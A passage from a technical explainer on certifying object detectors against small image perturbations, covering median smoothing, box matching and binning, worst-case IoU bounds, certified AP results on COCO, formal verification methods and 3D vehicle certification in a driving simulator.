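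In the single list, one unreliable detection ruins the certificates of all three objects, although all three medians are correct. If the pedestrian had been to the right of the other two, only the last slot would have been affected. False detections shift the objects the other way. If the detector also reports a reflection at the far left on 10 per cent of the runs, every object moves one slot later on those runs, and the lower limit for each becomes the position of its left-hand neighbour.

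Misses accumulate along a sorted list. Suppose 20 pedestrians stand in a row, and the detector finds each one on 98 per cent of the runs, independently of the others. The 2 per cent miss rate for each pedestrian is well within the 5 per cent limit. But the third slot holds the third pedestrian only when the detector finds all of the first three, which happens on 94 per cent of the runs, so only the first two slots keep a tight certificate.

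The confidence threshold therefore matters too, since lowering it admits weak boxes that appear and disappear. In Chiang and colleagues' tests with a single list, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.1 reduced the share of real objects with a certified box from 6.8 to 3.8 per cent when they sorted by location. When they sorted by score, the share rose from 6.0 to 7.0 per cent. This fits the explanation above, because a weak box can land anywhere in a list sorted by location but goes to the end of one sorted by score.

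Sorting by location nevertheless gave better results in most of the comparisons. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the draft's 500 images were too few to distinguish the sorting methods, and the published comparison uses all 5,000.

### Dividing the boxes into bins

Binning divides the boxes of each run into groups and encodes each group as a separate vector. A missing or extra box can then shift only the later slots in its own bin. Chiang and colleagues describe a dog that the detector finds only under some noise samples. If boxes are binned by label, the dog doesn't affect the certificates for any cars. In their illustration with three boxes, copying the list directly aligns none of the boxes between two runs, sorting by location aligns one, and binning before sorting aligns all three.

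They tried three kinds of bin:

- Label bins keep each class separate. They don't help in a crowd of pedestrians, where all the boxes have the same label.
- Location bins divide the image into a grid of 3 by 3 cells and assign each box to the cell that contains its centre. In the row of 20 pedestrians, each of the three cells along that row would hold six or seven, so two could keep a tight certificate in each cell instead of two in the whole row.
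- Combined bins use both the label and the cell. Only objects of the same class in the same part of the image can then shift each other.

Combined bins gave the best results, but with any binning, an object near a boundary can fall on either side of it. In a 416-pixel image, the first vertical grid line is at pixel 138.7. If a box's centre is at pixel 138 on average, with a normal spread of 3 pixels, it falls in the left-hand cell on 59 per cent of runs and in the middle cell on 41 per cent. The left-hand cell then yields the box but no certificate for it, although the detector found the object every time and placed it accurately. The centre would have to be about 5 pixels from the line to fall in the wrong cell on fewer than 5 per cent of runs.

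The result can be worse near a point where two grid lines cross. If a quarter of the runs put the centre in each of four cells, each cell lacks the box in 75 per cent of the runs, and the smoothed detector reports no object. Finer bins would isolate objects better but put more of them close to a boundary.

### Boxes that no run produced

The medians of the four coordinates can come from different runs, so the smoothed box can differ from every box the detector returned. This can happen, for example, when the detector places a single box in one of three positions, each on a third of the runs.

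| Box | Left | Right | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| B | 150 | 200 | 20 | 120 |
| C | 250 | 300 | 280 | 380 |
| Median of each coordinate | 150 | 200 | 150 | 250 |

The median box takes its left and right edges from B and its top and bottom from A, and it doesn't overlap any of the three boxes. A slot can contain such a mixture when the encoder sorts boxes by score and the order of three similar objects keeps changing.

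If more than half of the runs return the same box, every median comes from that box, which limits the damage. The median box's edges are also always in the right order, because the left edge is never beyond the right edge in any run, and sorting each edge's values preserves this.

The certificate's limits also show when the median box may be far from most of the boxes the detector returned. With 2,000 runs, at most 101 lie beyond any one limit. A box has eight limits on its position, so at most 808 runs violate at least one of them, and at least 1,192 return a box within all eight. If the limits are narrow, the median box is therefore close to the boxes from most runs. In the example above, the limits are wide enough to include all three positions.

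*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) avoids composite boxes by treating each output as a whole. It defines the distance between two boxes as 1 − IoU, collects the boxes from many noisy runs, and returns the one with the smallest median distance to the rest, so the result is always a box that some run produced.

To certify the chosen box, they draw a fresh set of noisy outputs and find a distance R from the box that contains a large share of them. At ε/σ = 1.44, with the settings from their face-detection test, this share is about 96 per cent. Under any attack within the radius, more than half of the noisy boxes still lie within R of the original choice. The box chosen on the attacked image may not be the ideal centre, so it has about half of the noisy boxes within 2R. With a small allowance for sampling error, the two groups must share at least one box, so the two choices are at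 most R + 2R = 3R apart.

This factor of three makes the certificate hard to obtain. To guarantee an IoU of 0.5 between the original and attacked outputs, R must be at most one sixth, so about 96 per cent of the noisy boxes must have an IoU of at least 0.83 with the chosen one.

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on MTCNN, a face detector, with 50 celebrity portraits from CelebA. At ε/σ = 2 and radii from 0.1 to 0.5, the median certificate guaranteed an IoU of at least 0.8 between the original and attacked boxes, with 99 per cent confidence. The test certified one box per photograph, so it doesn't show how to match several objects between runs.

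### Labels that few runs predicted

The median label also depends on the arbitrary order of the classes. Chiang and colleagues tested their detectors on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. In its list of classes, "car" is third, "airplane" fifth and "truck" eighth. If the detector labels a van "car" in 49 per cent of runs, "truck" in 49 per cent and "airplane" in 2 per cent, the median label is "airplane".

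A certified label can't go wrong in this way. Chiang and colleagues certify a label only if its lower and upper limits are equal, so all the values from the 102nd to the 1,899th must be the same. This means that at least 1,798 of the 2,000 runs, or about 90 per cent, must agree on the class. The van's label doesn't meet this condition, so it has no guarantee.

Label bins prevent the strange median because every box in a bin has the same label. But a box is then missing from a bin whenever a run gives it a different label. The van is missing from the car bin in 51 per cent of runs, from the truck bin in 51 per cent and from the airplane bin in 98 per cent. All three medians are infinite, so the smoothed detector doesn't report the van, although every run found it. Without label bins, it would report a correctly placed box with an absurd label, which is a less dangerous error for a car that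 only has to avoid obstacles.

### Other ways to match boxes

Some detectors already have fixed slots inside them. SSD and several versions of YOLO start from a fixed list of template boxes called anchors. For each anchor, the network predicts a shift and resize, an object class and a confidence score. Before NMS, the list of predictions has the same length and order for every image.

*IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) uses this list for formal verification, which calculates limits on the network's output over all permitted changes to the image and adds no noise. An attack could change which anchor scores highest. For example, if one anchor's score can range from 0.5 to 0.9 and another's from 0.7 to 0.8, either could score highest. *IoUCert* therefore keeps every anchor that could score highest and checks that each would give the right class and enough overlap with the true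 box.

They applied the method to SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, using 50 images from each dataset. To keep the computation manageable, they replaced one type of layer with a simpler one and considered a single object per image. They leave multiple objects and the interactions in NMS to future work, so their method does not solve the matching problem.

Anchors could also serve as slots for percentile smoothing. An anchor never goes missing, and one object can't shift another object's slot. But the operator would have to work out which boxes NMS could output given thousands of uncertain ones, and noise could change which of several neighbouring anchors represents an object. Neither Chiang and colleagues nor Brückner and colleagues tested this combination.

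*COMMIT* (2024), which certifies systems that combine a camera with a laser scanner, focuses on the vehicle directly in front. It calls the extension to several objects "straightforward via box alignment". The examples above suggest that the alignment is easy to define but can prevent a reliably detected object from being certified.

Chiang and colleagues suggest learning the encoder from data as future work. For example, a network could learn to assign the same object to the same slot under different noise. As with the denoiser, the guarantee would still hold if the operator fixed the encoder in advance and applied it to each run separately. In their overview of certified object detection, Lébé and colleagues name median smoothing as the only method based on randomized smoothing and mention no later replacement for sorting and binning.

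## Certifying a bounding box and scoring a whole detector

After encoding and smoothing, each certified slot holds a label and four intervals, one for each edge of a box. In testing, a box usually counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is high enough, so Chiang and colleagues convert the four intervals into the lowest IoU that any attack within the radius could cause. They then score the whole detector by counting the boxes whose lowest IoU is still high enough.

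### From four intervals to a worst-case IoU

The test for one box has three steps.

1. Check whether the box could shrink to nothing. If the lower limit of the right edge doesn't exceed the upper limit of the left edge, or the same is true of the top and bottom edges, the worst-case IoU is 0.
2. Otherwise, put each edge at one of its two limits. This gives 2⁴ = 16 extreme boxes. Compute the IoU of each one with the true box.
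3. Take the smallest of the 16 values and compare it with the threshold, 0.5.

A box is certifiably correct if its worst-case IoU is above 0.5 and its label is certified. The table shows examples in which the smoothed box matches the true box exactly and every edge has the same limit.

| True box, in pixels | Limit on each edge | Worst extreme box | Worst-case IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
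| 100 by 100 | ±10 | 80 by 80 | 0.64 | Passes |
| 100 by 100 | ±15 | 70 by 70 | 0.49 | Fails |
| 40 by 40 | ±10 | 20 by 20 | 0.25 | Fails |
| 20 by 50 | ±4.9 | 10.2 by 40.2 | 0.41 | Fails |

Among the extreme boxes, the smallest has the lowest IoU in all four cases. For the first square, the largest box (120 by 120) has an IoU of 0.69, and a diagonal shift of 10 pixels gives 0.68.

A square passes if its edges can move by less than 14.6 per cent of its side. In the earlier example, a box edge with a standard deviation of 3 pixels under noise had a limit of ±4.9 pixels with 2,000 runs, so a square would need sides of at least about 34 pixels to pass. The last row of the table could be a distant pedestrian, whose box fails because it is so narrow. The larger box of a pedestrian close to the car would still pass with a limit of ±4.9 pixels.

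Any error in the smoothed box uses up part of the tolerance. Suppose the smoothed box is the right size but 20 pixels too far to the right of a 100-pixel square. Its IoU is 0.67, so it counts as correct without an attack. With limits of ±10 pixels, its worst-case IoU is 0.45 and it fails. The worst box here has moved another 10 pixels to the right and lost 20 pixels of height, so checking only the smallest box would miss it.

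### Why the extremes are enough

The four intervals allow infinitely many boxes, but the worst one is always among the 16. Suppose three edges stay fixed while the left edge moves from left to right. The IoU rises until the left edge meets the true one, because the box is losing area outside the true box. After that, the box loses area that overlaps the true box, and the IoU falls. The lowest IoU over any interval is therefore at one of its two ends.

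The same holds for the other edges. If we start with any box within the limits and move each edge in turn to whichever end of its range gives the lower IoU, the IoU never rises and we end with one of the 16 extreme boxes. Step 1 is necessary because some of the 16 boxes could otherwise have a negative width or height.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, use the derivatives of the IoU to prove the single peak. Their text correctly places the minimum at one of the corners of the whole set, but their formula for it, read literally, includes only two boxes, with all four coordinates at their lower limits or all four at their upper limits. For the 100-pixel square with limits of ±10, both of these boxes are diagonal shifts, so implementing the formula literally would give 0.68 instead of 0.64.

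The exact minimum is also much tighter than a bound computed step by step. For the same square, the overlap is between 6,400 and 10,000 square pixels, and the area of the predicted box is between 6,400 and 14,400. Combining the smallest overlap with the largest area gives an IoU of 6,400/18,000, or 0.36, and the square would fail. No possible box has an IoU this low, because a box can't have both at once.

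All of this requires the true box, which is available for a test set but not for a new image. Cullen and colleagues make a similar point about certified classifiers, whose published scores assume that someone knows the true class. On a new image, the operator can instead compare the 16 extremes with the smoothed box, but this comparison measures stability, not accuracy.

### Certified recall, precision and AP

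Recall measures how many of the real objects a detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Chiang and colleagues define certified versions of both:

certified recall = certifiably correct boxes / real objects

certified precision = certifiably correct boxes / largest number of boxes possible under attack

Suppose an image contains four objects. The smoothed detector reports three boxes, all correct, but only two are certifiably correct. An attack could make the detector report up to five boxes. Recall is 3/4 and precision is 3/3, while certified recall is 2/4 and certified precision is 2/5.

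The sentinel values give the largest possible number of boxes. With 2,000 runs at ε = 0.36, the count includes every slot that holds a box in at least 102 runs, because an attack might fill any of them. The paper calls these slots "certifiably non-empty", but that term describes slots that no attack can empty, and there are too few of those to give an upper bound. The published results suggest that this is only a wording error, since the number of boxes they imply rises with the radius, as the correct count would.

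Certified precision is pessimistic because it combines the smallest possible number of correct boxes with the largest possible number of boxes. An attacker might need one change to the image to suppress a correct box and a different change to create a false one.

Lowering the score threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve. The threshold affects which boxes each noisy run returns, and therefore how the encoder sorts them, so each threshold produces a different smoothed detector. Chiang and colleagues used five thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.8, and took the area under the resulting steps as a lower bound on certified AP. The table shows their best configuration for YOLOv3, a detector that predicts all its boxes in one pass.

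| Score threshold | Recall | Certified recall | Precision | Certified precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20.9% | 11.4% | 91.9% | 29.7% |
| 0.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 87.3% | 25.9% |
| 0.4 | 29.2% | 14.4% | 81.7% | 21.3% |
| 0.2 | 34.2% | 15.0% | 71.9% | 15.1% |
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 14.7% | 60.3% | 10.1% |

The first step is 11.44 per cent wide and 29.73 per cent high, so its area is 3.40 per cent. The next three steps add 0.49, 0.22 and 0.10 percentage points. The last adds nothing because certified recall no longer rises, so the total is 4.21 per cent.

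Between 11 and 15 per cent of objects have a certificate, depending on the threshold, and at the strictest threshold 55 per cent of the correctly detected objects have one. Certified AP is much lower, at 4.2 per cent, because it is the product of a low recall and a low precision.

Using only five thresholds also lowers the score. The first step, which applies the precision at threshold 0.8 to every lower recall, makes up about four fifths of the area. In the table, certified precision rises steadily with the threshold, so thresholds above 0.8 would probably add some area. Ordinary AP has less room to increase, since its precision at 0.8 is already 92 per cent.

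### The COCO results from 2020

Chiang and colleagues tested their detectors on 5,000 MS-COCO images with σ = 0.25, ε = 0.36, 2,000 noisy copies per image and an IoU threshold of 0.5. The unsmoothed YOLOv3 had an AP of 48.66 per cent. The best smoothed configuration had an AP of about 32 per cent, so smoothing reduced AP by about a third even without an attack. The certified AP was about 4.2 per cent.

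The encoder made a large difference to both scores.

| Bins | Boxes sorted by | AP after smoothing | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Score | 17.60% | 1.24% |
| None | Location | 21.51% | 1.24% |
| Label | Score | 25.27% | 2.67% |
| Label | Location | 29.75% | 3.32% |
| Location | Score | 27.48% | 3.23% |
| Location | Location | 28.90% | 2.67% |
| Both | Score | 30.32% | 3.97% |
| Both | Location | 32.04% | 4.18% |

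Either kind of bin at least doubled the certified AP, and using both more than tripled it. Sorting had a smaller effect. Location sorting gave a higher AP in every case, but it lowered the certified AP when the bins were also based on location.

The best setting also depends on the threshold. With both kinds of bin and a threshold of 0.1, sorting by score certified 16.0 per cent of the objects, compared with 14.7 per cent for sorting by location, and had higher certified precision. Sorting by score may therefore suit an operator who wants to certify as many objects as possible and can tolerate false boxes, even though its certified AP is slightly lower.

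Denoising had the largest effect. Without it, the best configuration's AP fell from 32.04 to 9.49 per cent, and its certified AP fell from 4.18 to 0.44 per cent. YOLOv3 was not trained on noisy images, and at a threshold of 0.8 it detected 8.9 per cent of the objects without the denoiser, compared with 20.9 per cent with it.

A better base detector didn't give a better certificate. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN are two-stage detectors, which first propose regions that may contain objects and then classify them.

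| Base detector | AP without smoothing | AP after smoothing | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Chiang and colleagues call this result surprising and give no explanation. All three detectors have a similar AP after smoothing, so their median boxes are about equally good. The certificate also depends on the outer percentiles, and the two-stage detectors' boxes may vary more from run to run, or disappear more often. The encoder's settings may also have favoured YOLOv3, because Chiang and colleagues chose them using that detector and reused them for the other two.

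To see the effect of the radius, they certified the first 500 images at four radii with a threshold of 0.8. The last column of the next table is certified recall divided by certified precision.

| Radius ε | Certified recall | Certified precision | Most boxes possible per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.1% | 89.3% | 18 |
| 0.10 | 13.5% | 63.1% | 21 |
| 0.25 | 10.8% | 41.4% | 26 |
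| 0.36 | 9.1% | 28.9% | 32 |
| 0.50 | 6.8% | 15.8% | 43 |

Precision falls faster than recall because the number of boxes the detector might report grows as the number of certified ones shrinks. At ε = 0.50, the detector keeps 42 per cent of its correct boxes, but the number it might report has more than doubled.

### How small a change of size 0.36 is

A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels has 519,168 values. A change of size 0.36 spread evenly over them alters each one by 0.36/√519,168, or 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about an eighth of one brightness level on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Spreading the change evenly gives the largest average, so no attack within the radius can alter the values by more than this on average. The noise that the operator adds has a standard deviation of 64 brightness levels, about 500 times that average change.

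The certificate also covers attacks that concentrate the change in one place. The same radius allows a change of about 5 levels to every colour value in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, or 92 levels to a single colour value.

The certified AP of 4.2 per cent applies to changes that a person would usually not see. Larger changes would leave even fewer certified boxes.

### Is the certificate loose or was the attack weak?

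The certificate allows recall to fall by up to 9 points at a threshold of 0.8 and by up to 23 points at 0.1, but the DAG attack reduced the smoothed detector's recall by only 1.1 per cent. Either real attacks can do far less damage than the certificate allows, or a better attack would have reduced recall further.

The certificate is probably loose, because it allows for the worst possible base model and treats each edge separately. The worst-case IoU is calculated as if a single attack could push all four edges to their worst limits at once. Suppose that each edge of a 100-pixel square responds linearly to the input, that an attack can move any one of them by 15 pixels, and that the four edges respond to four perpendicular directions in input space. An attack that moves all four equally must divide the radius between them, so it can move each by only 7.5 pixels. The true worst-case IoU is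 then 0.72, but the test uses 15 pixels for every edge and gives 0.49, so the box fails.

The size of this loss depends on the detector. If one small change to the image moved all four edges inward, the test would be exact. But if every edge moves in the same direction, the box shifts without shrinking, and the worst-case IoU is 0.57 for a diagonal shift of 15 pixels. *Center Smoothing* avoids the separate limits by treating the box as a whole, though its factor of three makes it hard to certify a high IoU.

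Matching also lowers certified AP considerably. With the same detector, denoiser and noise, a better encoder raised it from 1.24 to 4.18 per cent, so most of the certified AP lost with the simplest encoder was unrelated to how well YOLOv3 finds objects. The best encoder still loses boxes near grid lines and in crowds, and nobody knows how many certificates a perfect one would recover.

However, the attack was weak. It used only 20 steps and five noisy samples per step, and it didn't try to move the boxes. The choice of target can matter a lot. Lébé and colleagues attacked FCOS, another standard detector, on runway images from the LARD collection, with changes of size 1. Attacking the classification reduced its mean average precision from 96.5 to 16.0, and attacking the box positions reduced it to 2.2. On the KITTI street scenes, these two attacks and DAG with 100 steps all did about equal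 damage. DAG cut the score from 78.7 to 37.3.

Chiang and colleagues give no result for the same attack on the unsmoothed YOLOv3. If 20 steps at a radius of 0.36 also did little damage to that model, the 1.1 per cent would reflect the weakness of the attack more than the effect of smoothing. The attack also did not target the encoder. An attack that did could, for example, try to push the centre of a box towards a grid line until neither cell holds it in more than half of the runs that matter, or until another object's box takes its slot.

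The separate limits and the matching losses show that the certificate is loose for at least some boxes, but the attack was too weak to show how loose it is on average. A more convincing test would attack box positions as well as labels, use many more noisy samples per step, and run the same attack on the unsmoothed detector.

### The reviewers' objections and the running cost

The NeurIPS reviewers criticised the experiments in Chiang and colleagues' draft more than the mathematics. The final paper addresses several of their criticisms but leaves others unresolved.

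| Objection | Final paper |
|---|---|
| Only the first 500 of 5,000 images | All 5,000 for the main results, but still 500 for the comparison of radii |
| Only one detector | Adds Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN |
| No AP, the standard measure | Adds AP at an IoU of 0.5, but not at 0.3 or 0.7 |
| No strong attack, ideally one designed for this defence | Reports the DAG attack, which isn't designed for it |
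| Nothing about speed | States the cost as 2,000 times that of one run, without timings |
| Certified rates too low for practical use | Agrees |

The objection to the small sample was justified, because the first 500 images were not typical of the rest. With the same settings, certified recall at a threshold of 0.8 was 9.1 per cent on the first 500 images and 11.4 per cent on all 5,000. This 2.3-point gap is larger than the differences between sorting methods in the draft, which were at most about 1.2 points.

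The missing IoU thresholds matter for users who need precise boxes. At a threshold of 0.7, a perfectly placed 100-pixel square tolerates limits of only ±8.2 pixels instead of ±14.6, so the certified AP would be below 4.2 per cent.

The repeated runs slow down normal use as well as certification. If one run of the denoiser and detector takes a thirtieth of a second, a single smoothed image takes 67 seconds. Lébé and colleagues consider the method hard to deploy wherever detection has to be fast. The runs are independent, so an operator with many processors could do them in parallel, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation or energy.

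An operator could reduce the number of runs to 100 per prediction, but the extra sampling error would mean that certifying a radius of 0.36 required the wider limits otherwise used for 0.49. Certified recall on the first 500 images was only about 7 per cent at a radius of 0.50. Even 100 runs per prediction are far too slow for most video.

### Formal verification of the box overlap

Formal verification doesn't need noise or repeated runs. Its guarantee applies to the original network and has no sampling error, but the output ranges it calculates tend to widen at every layer.

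Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues ran existing verification tools on the network, then applied the exact IoU bound described above. Their networks were small and returned the four coordinates of a single box, so they needed no NMS or matching. They tested 40 runway images from LARD, resized to 256 by 256 pixels, and counted the boxes whose worst-case IoU was at least 0.5. In the next table, the attacker may change every pixel value independently by up to the stated amount. The ranges come from CROWN, the most precise of the three tools they tried.

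| Largest change to each value | Certified with step-by-step IoU bound | Certified with exact IoU bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |

The exact bound accounted for most of the difference between a useful certificate and none, and it added negligible computation. The results also depended on the ranges fed into the bound. With the simplest tool, which passes plain intervals through the network, neither version certified any boxes.

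These changes are about as small as those in the COCO experiments. Altering every value in an image of this size by 0.0008 changes the image by 0.35 in ℓ2 norm, so a percentile certificate for ε = 0.36 would cover all the attacks in the table. The certified rates aren't comparable, because finding one runway is much easier than finding many objects from 80 classes.

Formal methods have an advantage when the operator can describe the change more precisely. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues also verified a uniform change of brightness, which shifts every pixel value by the same amount. For changes of up to 0.006, the exact bound certified 86.1 per cent of the runway boxes. Such a change has an ℓ2 size of up to 2.7, far larger than median smoothing can certify at σ = 0.25. Certifying it is feasible because a single number determines the brightness change, whereas an ℓ2 attacker can choose every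 pixel value separately.

Results were again poor for the smallest boxes. Along one simulated approach to the runway, a brightness change of 0.002 had little effect on most images, but the worst-case IoU fell as low as 0.34 when the aircraft was far away.

Brückner and colleagues extended the exact bound to real detectors in *IoUCert*. Because these detectors move and resize anchors, the verifier calculates ranges for a box's centre, width and height. Converting these to separate ranges for the corners loses information. Suppose the centre of a 100-pixel square can move by up to 5 pixels in each direction and its width and height can change by up to 10. Each edge can then move by up to 10 pixels, and the test with 16 boxes gives a worst-case IoU of 0.64, from an 80-by-80 box. But the sides are never shorter than 90 pixels, and the true worst-case IoU is 0.81.

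*IoUCert* therefore keeps the limits on the centre and size and searches for the worst corners that satisfy them. The lowest and highest IoU always occur among 169 combinations of positions, 13 for the horizontal edges times 13 for the vertical ones, so the method only has to check those. It then classifies the detector as robust, not robust or unknown for that image. In one runway example, it found a change to the image that reduced YOLOv3's IoU from 0.89 to 0.11.

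The method can take minutes per image. Brückner and colleagues note that current verifiers have difficulty with newer versions of YOLO, which use attention layers or predict boxes without anchors.

Verification work in 2025 also used small or modified detectors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a YOLO task with images of 52 by 52 pixels and a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone. The task required at least one of the 845 candidate boxes to keep predicting the right object with a high enough score, a weaker requirement than a correct final list of boxes after NMS. Lébé and colleagues describe another modified YOLOv2, which Nirala and Sarkar trained and certified in 2025 to find runways in crops of 128 by 128 pixels.

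### Verifying full-size detectors against random changes

In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) verify original YOLO networks at full size, including NMS. They estimate that even basic formal verification of such a network could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a 640 by 640 pixel input. So they run the detector on inputs changed at random within the permitted radius and use the results to estimate a range for each output.

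They then check whether NMS could lose the object for any outputs in these ranges. It can't if one candidate box always has the right label, a high enough score and enough overlap with the true box, and any higher-scoring box that might delete it also overlaps the true box enough. In that case, NMS keeps either the candidate or a higher-scoring box that overlaps enough. If the check fails, they test whether the detector can produce the outputs that caused the failure, remove those outputs from the ranges if it apparently can't, and repeat the check.

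The result guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the detector keeps finding the object under at least a share 1 − α of random changes. For α = 1 per cent and 99.9 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 2,440 runs to estimate the ranges, similar to the number median smoothing uses. But this guarantee applies to the original detector, so the operator needs only one run per image afterwards and loses no accuracy.

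But an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. Suppose an output is a linear function of the 1.2 million values in a 640 by 640 colour image. A random change drawn evenly from within an ℓ2 radius typically moves this output about 1/1,100 as far as the worst change within that radius. A detector could pass the random test easily and still fail against a simple attack. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is probabilistic. It is better suited to sensor noise than to attacks.

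Median smoothing can certify against the worst attack because the random noise is part of the deployed detector. The noise is also why the method needs repeated runs, which Liu and colleagues avoid.

| Method | Detector | Several objects? | Includes NMS? | Covers the worst attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Smoothed YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a stated confidence |
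| Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues | Small networks that return one box | No | No | Yes |
| Brückner and colleagues | SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, with simplified layers | No | Only as the choice of the top box | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Original YOLO networks | One object at a time | Yes | No, random changes only |

### Where the figures stand in 2026

The 2020 result is still the main reference point for certifying many objects at once. In their 2026 overview, Lébé and colleagues say certified detection is at an early stage, and they list no certified AP for a general-purpose detector after Chiang and colleagues' 4.2 per cent. They also say the formal methods cannot yet be applied to large detectors and datasets.

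Newer detectors are more accurate than YOLOv3, but the Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN results show that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily raise certified AP. The COCO experiments suggest that improving denoising and matching is more promising, since the denoiser raised the best certified AP more than ninefold and the encoder more than threefold. Neither gain required changing the detector or the percentile bound.

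## Certifying other measurements: 3D boxes, image quality and watermarks

The percentile bound holds for any number a model computes from a noisy input. To use it for another output, the operator must choose which number to certify, where to add the noise, and which attacks the certificate should cover. Researchers have tested the following combinations of these choices.

| Task | Certified number | Where the noise enters | Attack covered |
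|---|---|---|---|
| 3D vehicle detection | Confidence, and each of a box's seven numbers | Pixels and laser points | The vehicle ahead turns or moves |
| Photo quality, pixel noise | Quality score | Pixels | Any small change to the pixels |
| Photo quality, feature noise | Quality score | 512 features inside the network | Small changes to the pixels, approximately |
| Watermark detection | Share of correctly decoded bits | Pixels | Any small change to the pixels |

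### A vehicle that turns or moves

If the car ahead turns by 10 degrees, many pixel values change by a lot, so the ℓ2 size of the change is far larger than smoothing can certify. But one number, the angle, describes the whole change. *COMMIT* uses this to certify detectors that rely on a camera, a LiDAR (a laser scanner that returns a cloud of 3D points), or both. It covers turns of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts that place the vehicle 10 to 15 metres away.

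*COMMIT* adds noise to the pixels and laser points rather than to the angle, and covers the angles with a fine grid. Some earlier certificates for classifiers smooth over the transformation itself, but this requires a formula for the transformation's effect on the input, and *COMMIT* notes that these changes to a vehicle have no such formula.

1. Choose grid angles 0.1 degrees apart.
2. Generate the image and the point cloud for each grid angle.
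3. Find M_x, the farthest that the image at any angle can be from the image at the nearest grid angle, and M_p, the same distance for the point cloud.
4. At each grid angle, compute percentile limits that reach as far as the angles in between.
5. Take the lowest of the lower limits and the highest of the upper limits.

In step 4, the usual ratio ε/σ becomes

√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²),

where σ_x is the noise level for pixels and σ_p the noise level for laser points. The formula comes from rescaling the point cloud until both inputs have the same noise level, then measuring the combined distance. If M_x/σ_x is 0.4 and M_p/σ_p is 0.3, the ratio is 0.5, and the median stays between the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles.

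Nobody can generate an input for every angle, so *COMMIT* assumes that no two inputs within a small interval differ by more than the inputs at its ends. A glint that appears and vanishes within one interval would break this assumption. *COMMIT* tests the assumption on random pairs of images but does not prove it. The rotation test used intervals of 0.06 degrees, narrower than the 0.1 degrees in the certificates, and covered images but not point clouds.

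Each scene needs 600 intervals with 1,000 noisy runs each, or 600,000 runs in total. The intervals produce about 8,400 limits for the box. For 95 per cent confidence that all of them hold, a union bound requires each to fail with a probability of at most 6 in a million. The operator also needs the same scene at every grid angle, which a simulator can supply but a car's camera can't, so the certificate is a test to run before deployment.

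### The overlap of boxes that can turn

*COMMIT* describes a 3D box by its centre, width, height, length and direction. The test for 2D boxes, which checks every combination of extreme edges, doesn't work for a box that can turn. For example, if the direction can be anything from 0 to 180 degrees, the box matches the true one at both ends of the range but not at 90 degrees.

*COMMIT* instead divides the smallest possible overlap by the largest possible combined volume:

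IoU ≥ h₁a₁ / (V_true + V_max − h₂a₂).

V_true is the volume of the true box, and V_max is the volume of the largest box within the limits. For the smallest box, h₁ is the least vertical overlap with the true box and a₁ is the least overlap on the ground. h₂ and a₂ are the same quantities for the largest box. Height needs no special treatment because the box turns only about a vertical axis.

To find a₁, *COMMIT* draws a convex outline around every position and direction that the smallest box's footprint could take. Each possible footprint lies inside this outline, so it can't have more area outside the true footprint than the outline does. *COMMIT* therefore sets a₁ to the area of the smallest box's footprint minus the area of the outline that falls outside the true footprint.

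This bound can be very loose. Suppose a car's footprint is 4 by 2 metres and the limits on its position and size are exact, but its direction can vary by 10 degrees either way. The outline covers 11.4 square metres, of which 3.4 lie outside the true footprint. The formula guarantees an IoU of only 0.40, while the true worst case is 0.83. With limits of 5 degrees, the guarantee is 0.64 and the true worst case is 0.90. With 30 degrees, the formula guarantees nothing. An operator should therefore apply it to one small interval of angles at a time and compare the limits with the true box for that angle.

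### Results in the simulator

*COMMIT* tested four detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 62 scenes for turning and 62 for shifting. The scenes differed in the car's colour and in whether they included buildings and pedestrians. The images were only 64 by 87 pixels. In the next table, "detected" is the share of scenes with a certified confidence above 0.8, and "placed" is the share with a certified IoU above 0.5.

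| Detector | Sensors | Turn up to 10°: detected / placed | Turn up to 30°: detected / placed | 10 to 15 metres: detected / placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 27% / 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 89% / 100% | 50% / 53% | 61% / 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The paper's introduction reports 100 per cent certified detection and 53 per cent certified IoU under rotation, but these figures come from different detectors. A safe car needs both guarantees for the same scene. For CLOCs with rotations of up to 30 degrees, the share of scenes with both guarantees could be from 3 to 50 per cent.

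Combining sensors helped CLOCs but not always FocalsConv, which did worse than the camera alone when the vehicle moved. *COMMIT* suggests that FocalsConv relies heavily on image features and concludes that how a system combines its sensors matters.

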